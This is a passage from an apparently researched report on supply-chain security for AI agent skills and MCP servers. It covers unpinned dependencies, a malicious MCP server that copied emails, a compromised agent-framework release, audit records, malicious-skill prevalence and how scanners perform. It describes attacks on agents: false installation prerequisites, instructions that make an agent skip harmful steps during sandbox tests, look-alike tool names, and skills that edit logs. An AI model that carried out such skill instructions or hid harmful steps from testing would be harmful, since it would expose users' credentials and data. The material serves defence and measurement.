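The 93.10% for MCP servers comes from 29 skills, so a few repositories could account for most of it. One skill, aegis-research-lab, still refers to postmark-mcp, the server that secretly copied emails, and other skills in the same repository depend on it. Postmark-mcp is no longer on npm, so a fresh installation should fail, but the reference is evidence that other people's instructions can keep referring to a known malicious server for months.

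The axios figure counts all 3,413 skills that lead to axios, but attackers compromised only certain releases. In the cases the researchers checked by hand, the instructions install axios without naming a version, so a user's risk depends on when she runs them. The last row of the table looks more reassuring. In 168 of the 194 cases, a reviewer had at least some chance of finding the problem in the top file, probably because many of these skills are themselves copies of the malicious ones.

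SkillDepAnalyzer records an outside service as a single item and does not list the packages inside it, so the bill of materials in the example would give only the GitHub server's name. Corelight looked at what can happen in the packages that are not listed.

### Why pinning one package did not fix the others

*Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports a finding by Corelight's James Lagermann from an administrator's workstation in the company's lab. Nobody edited the configuration, which named one exact release of an MCP server, but over five weeks the server ran with 15 different sets of packages. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the standard software kit for MCP and the packages that handled encryption and login tokens.

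Code in any of these packages runs with the server's access. In one week, this workstation's MCP servers connected more than 1,600 times to 11 management systems, including the company's firewall.

The pin failed because it covered only one package. A package's author usually states a range of acceptable versions for each other package it needs. Suppose an operator pins a server at version 2.0, and the server requires version 5.0 or later of an encryption package. On Monday the newest version of the encryption package is 5.1, so the install tool fetches that. On Thursday somebody publishes 5.2, and the next time the tool builds the server's environment (the folder that holds its packages), it fetches 5.2, even though the server is still at version 2.0 and the operator's settings are still correct.

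A narrower range does not solve this. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* points out that even ~1.2.3, a range that allows only small corrections such as 1.2.4, would have let in the harmful releases in the attacks it covers, because the attackers published them as small corrections. Archestra's *Every 10th MCP server is one person* recommends pinning, which stops anyone from silently swapping the package the operator names, but the Corelight test shows that this protection doesn't extend to that package's dependencies.

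One server in the lab came with a lock file that fixed the version of every package, but the launcher, uvx (the Python equivalent of npx), did not use it. Instead, uvx worked from the version ranges in the package's metadata and chose versions of the roughly 60 dependencies again whenever it rebuilt the environment. An operator who sees a lock file in a project therefore has to check that her install command uses it.

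Rebuilding was common. One server started 162 times in a week, mostly from a stored environment, but the launcher's storage held 19 builds of the same release, about one every two days.

Frequent rebuilding matters because harmful releases are often available only briefly. On 17 November 2026, an attacker published two altered versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents, on PyPI. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) gives upload times of 20:35 and 21:08 UTC, and both versions were gone by 21:30. According to *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (Help Net Security, 2026), the framework kept working while the added code collected passwords and keys. That code ran whenever Python started, even if nobody used the framework.

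A workstation that rebuilds an environment every two days has about a 2% chance of doing so during a particular 55-minute period. Among a thousand such workstations, about 20 would have fetched a harmful release in that time if their servers used agent-framework and accepted its newest version.

Corelight also reviewed 35 MCP servers from its lab and two vendors' catalogs. For 23 of them, the recommended installation would fetch packages from a public registry at every start, every installation or every new build of the server's image. This is evidence that the weakness is common, but some of the 23 may be much more stable than the one in the lab, because an operator who installs once and leaves the result alone won't see the packages change every other day.

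### Freezing and patching

To keep versions from changing, Corelight fixed each of five servers to one commit (a saved state of its source code) and installed the packages once from a lock file with fingerprints. The team then started the servers without the launcher and turned off their update checks. Over the next two weeks, the servers started 457 times in total, and each server's package list still matched the one from installation day.

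This is expected once nothing fetches packages anymore, but it was worth checking because a program may have an update mechanism that its operator doesn't know about. The comparison would still miss a change if someone with access to the computer edited a file inside a package without changing the package's name or version. Comparing fingerprints of the installed files would be a stricter check.

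Frozen code goes out of date. When the team froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of those packages mattered for security. Lagermann told Zorz that he has the servers he maintains checked for vulnerabilities every night, updates any affected server the next morning and records the changes. A company with a security team can do this, but a person whose agent installed a server for one afternoon's work probably won't, and may not know the server is there.

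Still, freezing versions seems the better default for the packages that a skill or a local MCP server depends on. In the ClawHub study of honest mistakes, text from an agent could reach the vulnerable function in only 3% of the skills that had a vulnerable dependency. But if an attacker has taken over a package, the harmful code can run as soon as the program starts, as it did with agent-framework. Patching quickly matters more for a server that accepts connections from other machines, since many more people can send it hostile input.

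An operator can also delay updates without stopping them. In IT Brew's *Developer tips*, Guillaume Valadon of the security company GitGuardian recommends a mirror, a company's own copy of a public registry, that holds back each new version for 24 to 72 hours. The mirror would also require a one-time approval for any package the company has not used before. The delay would have kept out both harmful releases of agent-framework. However, it also delays urgent fixes, so somebody needs the authority to release them early. The delay works only if other people find the problem within three days, but the npm campaign that reached a Codex user through her Downloads folder had gone unnoticed for about two years.

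Reviewing code before each update addresses slower attacks. Bishop Fox, a security-testing company, recommends that organizations keep an internal registry and review new code before they change a pinned version. Docker similarly ties each MCP server in its catalog to a commit and treats every update as a separate proposal. AI agents inspect the changes, and a person makes the final decision. This also produces a dated record of what changed and who accepted it. However, a commit covers only the server's own code, and the packages it depends on stay the same only if the build uses a lock file.

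### Servers that run on the publisher's machines

A user can't lock the version of a server that runs on somebody else's computer, because the publisher can replace the program behind its address at any time. Even if the publisher has a public repository, the server may run different code. The research lead of Ox Security, which sells supply-chain security tools, makes this point in The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026).

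Ox Security's *Plug and Pray* report, from November 2026, suggests that most MCP servers run on infrastructure their publishers control. The company examined 542,207 components from npm, PyPI, MCP catalogs and skill catalogs between July and October. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 67% of the MCP servers ran on such infrastructure, so Ox could not verify their code. It could identify the source code's owner for only 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages.

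Control of a server's address can also change. Ox's earlier count, published in October, found that 15,465 listed servers shared 5,095 host names and that 2.3% of those names no longer led anywhere. Six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. Whoever registered one would receive requests from every agent still set up to call the old server, much as whoever claims an unowned package name receives the installations meant for it.

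Ox also found that 82%, almost certainly of the MCP servers it had flagged, were malicious in the first version it observed. Infosecurity Magazine gives this figure directly after those for MCP servers in general and doesn't specify the group it covers. If it covered all MCP servers, four out of five would be malicious, and nothing else in the findings suggests that. The figure shouldn't be applied to malicious skills or npm packages without further evidence.

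On that reading, a tool that watches for changes would miss most malicious MCP servers, because they never had a clean version to compare with. Only the remaining 18% would resemble postmark-mcp, which turned harmful after people had started using it. The true share that began clean may be somewhat higher, because Ox started observing in July and would count a server that turned malicious in June as malicious from the start. Anyone who first looked at postmark-mcp on its third day would have made the same mistake.

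The 18% could also do more than 18% of the harm. An attacker who changes a server that people already use doesn't have to find users for it, as they would with a new malicious server. So change detection is still worth having, as long as the operator doesn't assume that an unchanged server is safe.

The user of a remote server can at least record what the server shows her agent. ai-tool-guard's *mcp drift detection* describes a function that fingerprints a tool's schema (the formal description of the values the tool accepts) and stores the fingerprint with the date. A later comparison flags any tool that is new or whose schema has changed. This would reveal that a calendar server had gained an operation for sending files. It would probably not have revealed the extra line in postmark-mcp, because sending a blind copy to a fixed address requires no new value from the agent.

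### The records an auditor would need

Suppose an auditor asks in December what one agent was able to do on the evening of 17 November, when the altered agent-framework releases were available. The files on the computer show its state in December. A log of the agent's actions covers the right evening but leaves out everything the agent could have done and didn't. To reconstruct its abilities, she would need dated records of several kinds:

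| Record | What it tells the auditor |
|---|---|
| Model, harness version and settings | Which commands needed approval, and whether the agent ran in a sandbox |
| Source, commit and file fingerprints of every skill, with dates of installation and removal | Which instructions and scripts the agent could load |
| The full package list for each build of each environment | Which versions could run that evening |
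| Commit of each local MCP server; address and tool schemas of each remote one | Which operations the agent could call |
| Copies of standing instructions and of tools the agent wrote itself | Changes that never passed through a catalog |
| Connected accounts, the permissions of each key, and network rules | How far the agent's access reached |
| The person or rule that approved each change | What the operator had agreed to |

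These records would let the auditor find the last build before the evening in question, look up agent-framework in its package list and see which keys the agent held at the time. Without the package list, she would know a server's pinned version but not which of several builds ran. Old builds may remain in a launcher's storage, as they did at Corelight, but anyone can clear that storage to free up disk space.

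The records need not take up much storage. A server that starts 162 times in a week may get a new environment only every other day, so the harness could compare the package list at each start and save it only when it has changed. Anyone who reads the differences between saved lists would also see capability creep as it happens.

Ordinary company software inventories are a poor record of what agents install. When an agent starts an MCP server with npx, no application registers itself with the operating system, so the inventory never includes the server, as Help Net Security notes. A small specialized program called eyebrow traces the parts of an agent's setup to exact versions, commits and fingerprints, and reports when one has changed. If it can't trace a source, it records that as a finding, so an auditor can tell a known gap from a clean result. For a remote server, it can record the certificate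 that proves the server's identity, but the certificate stays valid whatever code the publisher runs.

The log of actions shows which abilities the agent used, but only if it records more than tool names. *package security problems for ai agents* describes how an agent may choose a malicious tool named "report" over a genuine one named "report_finance" because of how its harness resolves similar names. An auditor who saw only "report" in the log would have to guess which tool ran, so each entry should also include the server and its version.

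Calls to MCP servers are fairly easy to log because each call sends definite values and gets a reply. The effects of skills are harder to trace. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) explains that a skill adds text to the model's context, where its effect depends on the rest of the conversation. An auditor can establish that an agent loaded a particular version of a skill before sending a file, but may be unable to show that the skill caused the agent to send it.

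Detailed logs are also a risk, because they can contain private data that passed through the agent. In *Where Apollo MCP Server Stands on the OWASP MCP Top 10*, Lawrence (2026) assesses her own company's server against a list of ten common MCP risks, including a lack of audit logs. The server can produce these logs, but it leaves sensitive values in them unless the operator specifies which ones to omit. The operator should also store the logs where the agent can't edit them, because a skill that can edit the agent's standing instructions can also edit a log in the same folder.

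For a remote server, even complete operator records would contain only the address, the schemas, the requests and the replies. The auditor would have to ask the publisher which code handled the agent's requests on 17 November.

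## How many skills are malicious, and how well scanners find them

A complete record shows an auditor which skills an agent had at a given time, but not whether any of them was malicious. To judge that, she needs to know how common malicious skills are and how accurate scanners are. Published figures for the share of skills that are malicious range from about 0.1% to nearly half, mainly because researchers and catalogs counted different things under similar names.

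The share of skills flagged in a single sample depends heavily on what is counted. Early in 2026, Snyk examined 3,984 skills from ClawHub and skills.sh. According to *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Snyk found at least one security issue in 1,467 skills (36.8%), a critical issue in 534 (13.4%), and a confirmed malicious payload in 76 (1.9%).

### From risky patterns to confirmed attacks

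Liu and colleagues' program found at least one of 14 risky patterns in 26.1% of 31,132 skills from their December 2025 crawl. This figure includes skills written carelessly as well as those written maliciously. They also found high-severity patterns in 5.2% of the skills and describe these as strongly suggesting malicious intent. However, the program took each pattern's severity from a fixed table, so nobody had examined what the developers of those skills intended.

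Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, checked such suspicions by running the skills. They started with 98,380 skills from the same two catalogs, SkillsMP and skills.rest, a month later. A search for risky patterns, partly done by a language model, flagged 4,287 of them. The researchers ran each flagged skill in isolation for up to 60 seconds, with fake passwords and keys planted as bait, and 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers reviewed these and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original 98,380. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools, such as password managers and programs for security testing.

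The share fell from 5.2% to 0.16%, roughly a thirtyfold drop. The two catalogs together had slightly more than doubled, which could explain only a small part of the drop. Most of it comes from requiring evidence of harmful behavior.

Liu and colleagues call their count of 157 a lower bound. Their first search could have missed attacks that matched no pattern, and 60 seconds is a short time to wait for harmful behavior to appear. When they rechecked 413 of the 4,130 suspects they had not confirmed, 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions to unfold. At that rate, they missed about 80 among the suspects alone. Another 93.2% of the rechecked skills contained triggers that had not fired in time. The paper doesn't establish how many of those would have done harm, so the true number of malicious skills could be much higher.

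Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) later re-examined the 157 skills in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* and confirmed only 95 as malicious. They judged 34 to be benign and the other 28 to be either harmful without apparent intent or too unclear to classify. Counting only the 95 would lower the share of malicious skills to about 0.10%. So 157 is a lower bound only if we accept the original reviewers' judgment of intent, and two careful teams differed on that judgment in more than a third of the cases.

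Other confirmed counts fall in a similar range. Zhao and colleagues used their own scanner, test runs and manual review to confirm 627 malicious skills among 66,157 from ClawHub, or 0.95%. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) scanned about 134,000 skills from three catalogs with settings meant to keep false alarms low. Reviewers confirmed 131 of the 359 flagged skills as malicious, about 0.10% of everything scanned. The paper reports a precision (the share of flags that were right) of 83%, but 131 of 359 is 36%, or 59% with the 80 hacking tools that the reviewers classed separately.

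Zhao and colleagues found a higher share of malicious skills on ClawHub than on SkillsMP. This is plausible, because attackers have uploaded skills to ClawHub in bulk, while SkillsMP also lists files that nobody meant to publish. The share also depends on when the skills are counted. Koi's first audit of ClawHub, which found 12% of skills malicious, came just after the ClawHavoc uploads.

Some later reports count malicious skills without giving the number examined. Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* reports a finding by the security company Acronis, but not how many skills Acronis searched or how many of the 575 were already in the ClawHavoc counts. The figure is evidence that attackers kept using OpenClaw skills to spread malware, but it doesn't show what share of skills were malicious. A count of 969 attributed to JFrog is equally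 hard to compare with the others unless it comes with the number of skills examined.

### What the catalogs' own scanners flag

The highest shares of flagged skills come from the catalogs' own scanners. Holzbauer and colleagues report that in March 2026 these scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23.0% on skills.sh and 6.0% on SkillsDirectory. ClawHub and skills.sh used different scanners, which accounts for most of the gap between them. When the researchers ran the same Cisco scanner on skills from both, it flagged 16.7% on ClawHub and 14.0% on skills.sh.

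Scanners also disagree about individual skills. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on the same 27,111 skills from skills.sh. Of these, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, 6,032 by only one, and 33 by all five. An operator could reject nearly a third of the skills or almost none, depending on how many scanners had to agree.

The researchers suspected that many flags were false because scanners usually check a skill without the project around it. A skill that uploads files to a server looks less suspicious inside the repository of a tool for publishing websites. To test this, they randomly sampled 3,000 pairings of a skill with its repository, using only skills that both Cisco's scanner and a GPT-5.3 model had rated as serious risks. In the 2,887 pairings they could evaluate, a language model compared the skill with the project's readme and a few of its files. In only 15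 of those pairings (0.52%), the skill fit a repository that itself looked suspicious and wasn't a security tool.

The 0.52% is a share of the skills that two scanners had flagged, not of all skills, and it leaves out ClawHub, whose skills have no repository to compare. It also measures whether the repository around a skill looks suspicious, which an attacker can influence. The Paperclip copies came with a full copy of a genuine project, so this comparison would probably have made them look less suspicious. Two people inspected 18 of the repositories and judged all of them benign. This is evidence that most of the flags were false, but the same result would still be plausible if as many as 15% of the repositories were malicious.

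By November, ClawHub was still showing warnings on a very large share of its skills. In the audit reports Yang and colleagues collected, 45.8% of about 84,600 skills carried a warning against installation from NVIDIA's scanner, skillspector. If 0.95% of ClawHub's skills are malicious, as Zhao and colleagues counted, and skillspector flags all of them, only about 2% of its warnings concern a malicious skill. Many of the other warnings may concern real carelessness or very broad access, but a user who sees the same advice each time can't tell those skills from malicious ones.

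| Share | Skills examined | What put a skill in the count |
|---|---|---|
| 46.8% | ClawHub, March 2026 | The catalog's scanners flagged it |
| 45.8% | About 84,600 on ClawHub | skillspector advised against installing it |
| 26.1% | 31,132 on SkillsMP and skills.rest | It had any of 14 risky patterns |
| 5.2% | The same 31,132 | It had a pattern rated high severity |
| 1.9% | Snyk's 3,984 on ClawHub and skills.sh | Snyk confirmed a malicious payload |
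| 0.95% | 66,157 on ClawHub | Zhao and colleagues confirmed it as malicious |
| 0.16% | 98,380 on SkillsMP and skills.rest | It did something suspicious when run, and two reviewers confirmed it |
| 0.10% | About 134,000 on three catalogs | Etteib and colleagues confirmed it as malicious |

### Pattern rules

Scanners work in three main ways. The simplest apply pattern rules, searching a skill's files for text that often appears in attacks, such as a command that downloads a script and immediately runs it. These scanners use little compute and produce the same result every time. ClawHub's own rules check a skill in about a twentieth of a second.

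Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills from seven collections. For scanners that use a language model, the table gives the range of results across three models.

| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills blocked | Benign skills blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rules | Rules | 7.4% | 0% |
| skillscan-security | Rules | 85.1% | 50.4% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | Rules | 36.1% | 12.0% |
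| Cisco's skill-scanner | Rules and language model | 88.1% to 95.1% | 16.6% to 17.8% |
| NVIDIA's skillspector | Rules | 52.0% | 17.3% |
| NVIDIA's skillspector | Rules and language model | 68.7% to 94.2% | 7.0% to 22.2% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | Language model agent | 79.8% to 87.5% | 7.3% to 13.6% |
| skill-vetter | Language model agent | 92.4% to 94.6% | 6.3% to 30.8% |

The rules do badly against attacks written in ordinary sentences. One skill in the test claimed to analyze lost Bitcoin and used the false prerequisite from ClawHavoc. The prerequisite contained no command that a rule could match.

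Stricter rules catch more attacks but also block more benign skills. One skillscan-security rule flags network access that a skill's author has not declared. It matched 48.3% of the malicious skills and 29.3% of the benign ones. Blocking every skill that matches this rule would therefore reject nearly three in ten benign skills.

### A language model that reads the skill

Other scanners give the instructions and scripts to a language model and ask whether they look harmful. This works much better than rules on attacks written as sentences. In one collection made up largely of such attacks, Cisco's scanner caught 7.5% with rules alone and 96.8% with a model added.

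In most of the attacks these scanners missed (64% to 90%, depending on the scanner), the rules or the model had detected the harmful content, but a later step rated it too low or dismissed it. In 92 of skill-vetter's 177 misses, the model detected malicious instructions but let the skill through because the folder contained no code to carry them out. That reasoning fails against the ClawHavoc campaign, which kept its malware outside the skill folder. A model in Cisco's scanner treated the false prerequisite in one of the campaign's "youtube-summarize" skills as a normal installation step for the user.

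Etteib and colleagues found the same weakness in a detector with a different design. To save money, they used a small model to select the ten passages in each skill that drew most of its attention, and a larger model to check only those. In a laboratory test with 21 malicious skills, the ten passages included the harmful one 95% of the time. In most of the detector's misses, the larger model received the harmful passage but classified it as safe.

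False alarms often occur because scanners flag an action without accounting for its purpose. The largest group in Yang and colleagues' analysis, 36% of the findings they examined, concerned access to keys, settings or other local data. For example, a skill for making phone calls had to send its key to the calling service that had issued it, and a scanner blocked the skill for doing so.

Better instructions can prevent some of these errors. Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's prompt to address the mistakes they had found, then tested it on new skills. On one set of 150 benign and 150 malicious skills, the new prompt with GPT-5.4 reduced false alarms from an average of 66 to 9 and misses from 11 to 6. The gain was less consistent on an unfamiliar collection, where the new prompt still missed 65 of 154 attacks with DeepSeek-V4.

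A model's verdict on the same skill may also vary between runs. When the researchers ran AI-Infra-Guard three times on the 129 skills they had kept from the group of 157, it gave inconsistent verdicts on 64% of them. These skills are unusually hard, since Liu and colleagues had labeled all of them malicious, and verdicts varied less on the other collections. Still, a publisher whose skill fails could resubmit it and hope it passes.

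### Running the skill in a sandbox

The third approach is to run the skill in a sandbox and observe what it does. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* describes SkillDetonate, a tool from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. SkillDetonate has an agent use the skill and records the operations that reach the operating system. When the agent reads something sensitive, such as a password file, the tool marks the data and tracks it through files, programs, network connections and the model's context. It can therefore recognize a theft even if the skill encodes the password before sending it. If the skill writes new instructions while running, SkillDetonate feeds them back to the agent so that later stages of the attack also run.

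*Cloak and Detonate* (2026) presents SkillDetonate, a tool for detecting malicious skills. In its developers' tests, the tool detected 96.7% of synthetic attacks and 87.3% of 622 real malicious skills, and falsely flagged about 2% of benign skills. The team also found that disguised versions of malicious skills got past most static scanners, which inspect files without running them.

The 622 real skills come from a collection of 703. The researchers left out the other 81 because they could not reproduce the skills' harmful effects in a single Linux sandbox. A catalog can't leave such skills out, so the researchers' argument that the exclusion makes the detection rate a conservative estimate is doubtful. If SkillDetonate missed all 81, it would detect about 77% of all 703.

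Even a skill that can run in the sandbox may do nothing harmful there. SkillDetonate records only the agent's actions, so it finds nothing if the agent skips the harmful instruction. According to Help Net Security, this is the main reason the tool misses real attacks, and an attacker can write instructions that make the agent skip the harmful step during a test. Testing also takes about two and a half minutes per skill, so 100,000 skills would take 174 days on one machine, or less than two days on a hundred.

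### What a good score depends on

The collection of 703 is part of *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a test set with 3,944 malicious skills. The researchers took the 703 from real catalogs and had a language model write 3,214 others, covering many types of attack. An agent ran each generated skill in a sandbox, and the researchers kept only those whose intended effect showed up in the records or in the agent's answers. For comparison, they added 4,000 of the most downloaded skills on ClawHub, which they treated as benign.

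They tested nine scanners designed for skills, some in more than one mode. The best reached an F1 score of 88.6%. F1 combines precision (P) with recall (R), the share of malicious skills that the scanner catches:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The strongest scanner caught 98.4% of attacks placed in code but did far worse on attacks that manipulate the agent through instructions. Rankings also depended heavily on the sample. VirusTotal's recall differed by 66 percentage points between the real skills alone and the whole set, enough to move it from near the bottom of the ranking to the top.

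This is because the real skills are very similar to one another. Two accounts published 81% of them, and 86.3% use a false prerequisite like ClawHavoc's. When Yang and colleagues removed duplicates across their collections, only 193 of the 703 remained, and they confirmed 148 of those as malicious. A scanner that recognizes one heavily copied skill can therefore get hundreds of correct answers. The same caution applies to SkillDetonate's 87.3%, since its 622 skills come from this collection.

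Benign test skills can also make a scanner look better than it is. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) reports that a rule-based scanner raised no false alarms on 270 benign skills, but these were generated for the test, and the paper acknowledges that real ones would be harder. *SkillGate* (2026) reports false-alarm rates of 50.4%, 17.4% and 1.13% for three scanners on 1,500 benign files. The paper's own tool had the lowest rate and caught 76.9% of the malicious files.

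skillspector offers a rough check on how far such tests carry over to a catalog. It blocked at most 22.2% of the benign skills in Yang and colleagues' test, yet it advised against 45.8% of the skills on ClawHub. Part of the gap arises because the researchers left out skills that were risky without being malicious. A catalog is full of those, and a scanner has to return some verdict on each.

### Why most alarms would be false

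When malicious skills are rare, most of a scanner's alarms can be false even if it flags few harmless skills. In a catalog of 100,000 skills with the same malicious share as the January crawl (157 of 98,380), about 160 would be malicious. A scanner that matched SkillDetonate's results on synthetic attacks, 97% detection and 2% false alarms, would catch about 155 of them. It would also flag about 2,000 harmless skills, so only about 7% of its roughly 2,150 alarms would be correct.

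In general, if p is the share of skills that are malicious, r is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are right is

pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

This example is an illustration because its inputs come from different samples. The 157 come from SkillsMP and skills.rest, while the other two rates come from an artificial test, and SkillDetonate has not been shown to produce only 2% false alarms on a whole catalog. The result depends mostly on p. The next table keeps the scanner the same and changes only the share of malicious skills.

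| Share of skills that are malicious | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10% (95 of 98,380, after the second review) | 94 | 3 | 1,998 | 4% |
| 0.16% (157 of 98,380) | 155 | 5 | 1,997 | 7% |
| 0.95% (627 of 66,157 on ClawHub) | 919 | 28 | 1,981 | 32% |
| 11.9% (341 of 2,857 in Koi's first audit) | 11,578 | 358 | 1,761 | 87% |

The same alarm would have been far more likely to be right on ClawHub in early February than on a typical catalog later. A lower detection rate changes that likelihood much less. If a scanner caught 87% of attacks, as SkillDetonate did on real skills, it would miss about 21 instead of 5 at the January share of malicious skills, but 6.5% of its alarms would still be right.

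At that share, a scanner that detects 97% of malicious skills would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.16%, or one in 645 benign skills, for half of its alarms to be correct. In Yang and colleagues' test, only ClawHub's own rules came close to that rate, with no false alarms on 591 benign skills, but they missed more than nine in ten attacks.

High precision in a balanced test can mislead when malicious skills are rare. Zhao and colleagues tested their scanner on 117 malicious and 117 benign skills, and about 80% of its alarms were correct. This implies that it wrongly flagged roughly 23% of the benign skills. At that rate, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct in a catalog where 0.16% of skills are malicious.

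A scanner whose alarms are usually wrong can still be useful to a catalog, because it reduces 100,000 skills to about 2,150 that need a closer look. One reviewer spending 15 minutes on each would need about 13 weeks. Blocking all 2,150 automatically would remove nearly 2,000 legitimate skills.

Of the 4,287 skills that Liu and colleagues' first search flagged, 3.7% were confirmed as malicious, compared with 21% of the 762 that also behaved suspiciously when run. Adding this different kind of check made the remaining flags more reliable, although each check also discarded some real attacks. The three passing results on TrojanPony's copy of ponytail suggest that a second scanner relying on the same signs as the first would add much less.

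## Rules for what an agent may install: the skill standard, catalogs and operators

A scanner's verdict stops an installation only if a catalog, harness or operator has a rule for acting on it. For skills, all three use the Agent Skills standard. Anthropic controlled the standard until 22 October 2026, when it gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects.

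### What changed hands

According to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), the foundation received the standard's name, logo, GitHub organization and website, agentskills.io. Anthropic had founded the foundation with OpenAI and the payments company Block in December 2025, and had already given it MCP. Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies will maintain the standard as individuals, and people can contribute without joining the foundation.

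More than 70 agent products now support the format. Anthropic also reports 1 million published skills and nearly 280 million installs. Jones attributes both totals to skills.sh in the foundation's announcement, *Agent Skills*. Because the totals cover only skills.sh, SkillsMP could already list 1.6 million skills in June. Installs have grown more than elevenfold since the end of March, when the total was 24.3 million.

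The transfer did not change the rules. Anthropic proposed starting with versioned releases, a formal process for proposals, and security guidance for people who write and install skills. The German site KIberblick points out in *Agent Skills wechseln zur Linux Foundation* (2026) that the specification has had no version number so far, so a harness maker who claims to support Agent Skills can't say which version of it the harness supports.

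A version number will matter more if the standard ever contains limits. If the standard later let an author state that a skill may not use any passwords, a harness built for today's standard would probably load the skill and ignore that line, while a user who read it would believe the limit applied. With a version number, the harness could recognize a rule it doesn't support and refuse the skill or warn the user.

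### What the standard asks of each party

Agent Skills' *Specification* requires very little of a publisher. The header of SKILL.md must give a name of up to 64 characters that matches the folder's name, and a description of up to 1,024 characters. The license, a free-text note on compatibility, the allowed-tools list and a "metadata" field for anything else are all optional. The author's name and the skill's version appear only as examples of what the metadata field might contain. Willison called the specification "quite heavily under-specified" in *Agent Skills* (December 2025), using the metadata field as his example.

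The project also supplies a program that validates skills, but it checks only the header and the naming rules. A user could easily mistake it for a safety check. A ClawHavoc skill with a valid header would pass, because its false prerequisite was in the instructions, where an author may write anything.

The specification places no duties on catalogs. A catalog could list a skill with no known author, no version and the same name as many others, and the skill would still conform to the specification.

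A harness usually looks for skills both in the user's own folders and in the project she is working on, which she may have just downloaded from a stranger. Agent Skills' separate guide for harness makers, *How to add skills support to your agent*, suggests that they consider loading a project's skills only if the user has marked its folder as trusted. This check is optional, and its protection is limited because a user can trust a folder before a harmful file arrives in it, as in the case of the Downloads folder.

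Some of the guide's other advice favors convenience, such as loading skills that break the naming rules (with a warning) and letting the model read a skill's own files without a permission prompt. The second recommendation is reasonable, because reading a file does not run anything and every reference page would otherwise produce a dialog. But an agent could then open a file like the Paperclip setup guide without the user noticing, and the user would depend on a prompt before the agent runs the command in it.

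### Proposals to declare what a skill needs

The header still has no field for listing the passwords, keys or other access that a skill needs. Pandey and colleagues found four proposals in the standard's public repository to add one, covering credentials, capabilities, required permissions and access to environment variables. All four were still open in late August, and there was no formal process for deciding on them.

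Some harness makers have added fields of their own. OpenClaw lets an author list the environment variables and programs that a skill needs, and ClawHub uses the list in its security analysis. Nous Research's *Creating Skills* describes a similar field in Hermes with a different name, so an author who wants to inform users of both has to list the same requirements twice. Even the allowed-tools field works differently across harnesses. In Claude Code it removes permission prompts, while Dreadnode, a security company with its own harness, treats the list as guidance for the agent and does not enforce it.

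These new fields may be more accurate than allowed-tools because authors have a reason to correct them. If a to-do list skill needs a key and its author forgets to declare it, the harness may not ask the user for the key, and the skill may fail. But the fields only list what a skill needs to start. They don't limit what it may read afterwards, so a skill that declares one key might still read others.

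Atlassian's *RFC-137-A*, a proposal for skills on the software company's platform, would have developers declare the permissions that a skill's tools require, such as read access to the project tracker Jira. Atlassian is well placed to enforce such a list because the tools run on its platform. Enforcement is harder in a general harness with a shell, where one command can read a file, use a key and contact a server. Such a harness would need a sandbox that blocks whatever the skill has not declared.

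Pandey and colleagues suggest that a catalog or an independent assessor, not the skill's author, should describe what a skill can do. This reviewer would read the skill's files and tie the description to the exact version it examined. Users wouldn't have to rely on the author's honesty, but the reviewer could still miss something. The researchers have not built such a system, and they leave open whether it would help users make better decisions.

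A newer standard, Agent Plugins 1.0.0, doesn't fill the gap either. Google announced it in August 2026, and its core maintainers come from Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel. It packages skills and MCP server settings together. Unlike the skill specification, it has a version number, but @IT's *煩雑化するAIスキル・MCPに一石を投じる共通規格「Agent Plugins 1.0.0」* (2026) shows that its main file needs only two lines, which give the address of the format's definition and the plugin's name.

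### Signatures from publishers

Until the standard requires more, protection depends on controls that different parties can adopt separately:

| Control | Who must act | What it establishes | Main cost | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Publisher, plus a catalog or harness that checks it | The holder of a certain key signed these exact files | Keeping keys safe and agreeing on a format | Whether the files are safe |
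| Catalog review | Catalog | A check of this version found no reason to reject it | Delay, reviewers' time and wrongly rejected skills | What the skill could reach on a particular machine |
| Approval prompt | Harness and user | A person had a chance to refuse | The user's attention | Whether she understood what she allowed |
| Private catalog or approved list | Operator | Someone responsible for the agent accepted the item | Staff time and slower access to new skills | How approved items behave together |

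To sign a skill, the publisher uses a secret key to compute a short code from the skill's files. Anyone with the matching public key can check the code, and the check fails if even a single character in the files has changed. The security vendor grith explains in *An agent skill can hand a stranger your shell* that a signature can show who published a skill and whether its contents changed, but not which passwords the skill may use or where it may send data. The skill specification has no field for a signature, so catalogs and harness makers would have to agree on one.

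Signatures would have made little difference in several of the cases described earlier. The publisher of postmark-mcp could have signed the harmful version. The Paperclip attacker could have signed the copies with a new key, and the check would have succeeded for any user who didn't know which key belonged to the real project. Signatures would have been most useful for the developer Akagi201. The attacker had stolen his GitHub access key, but if he had kept his signing key somewhere else, the files the attacker added would have had no valid signature.

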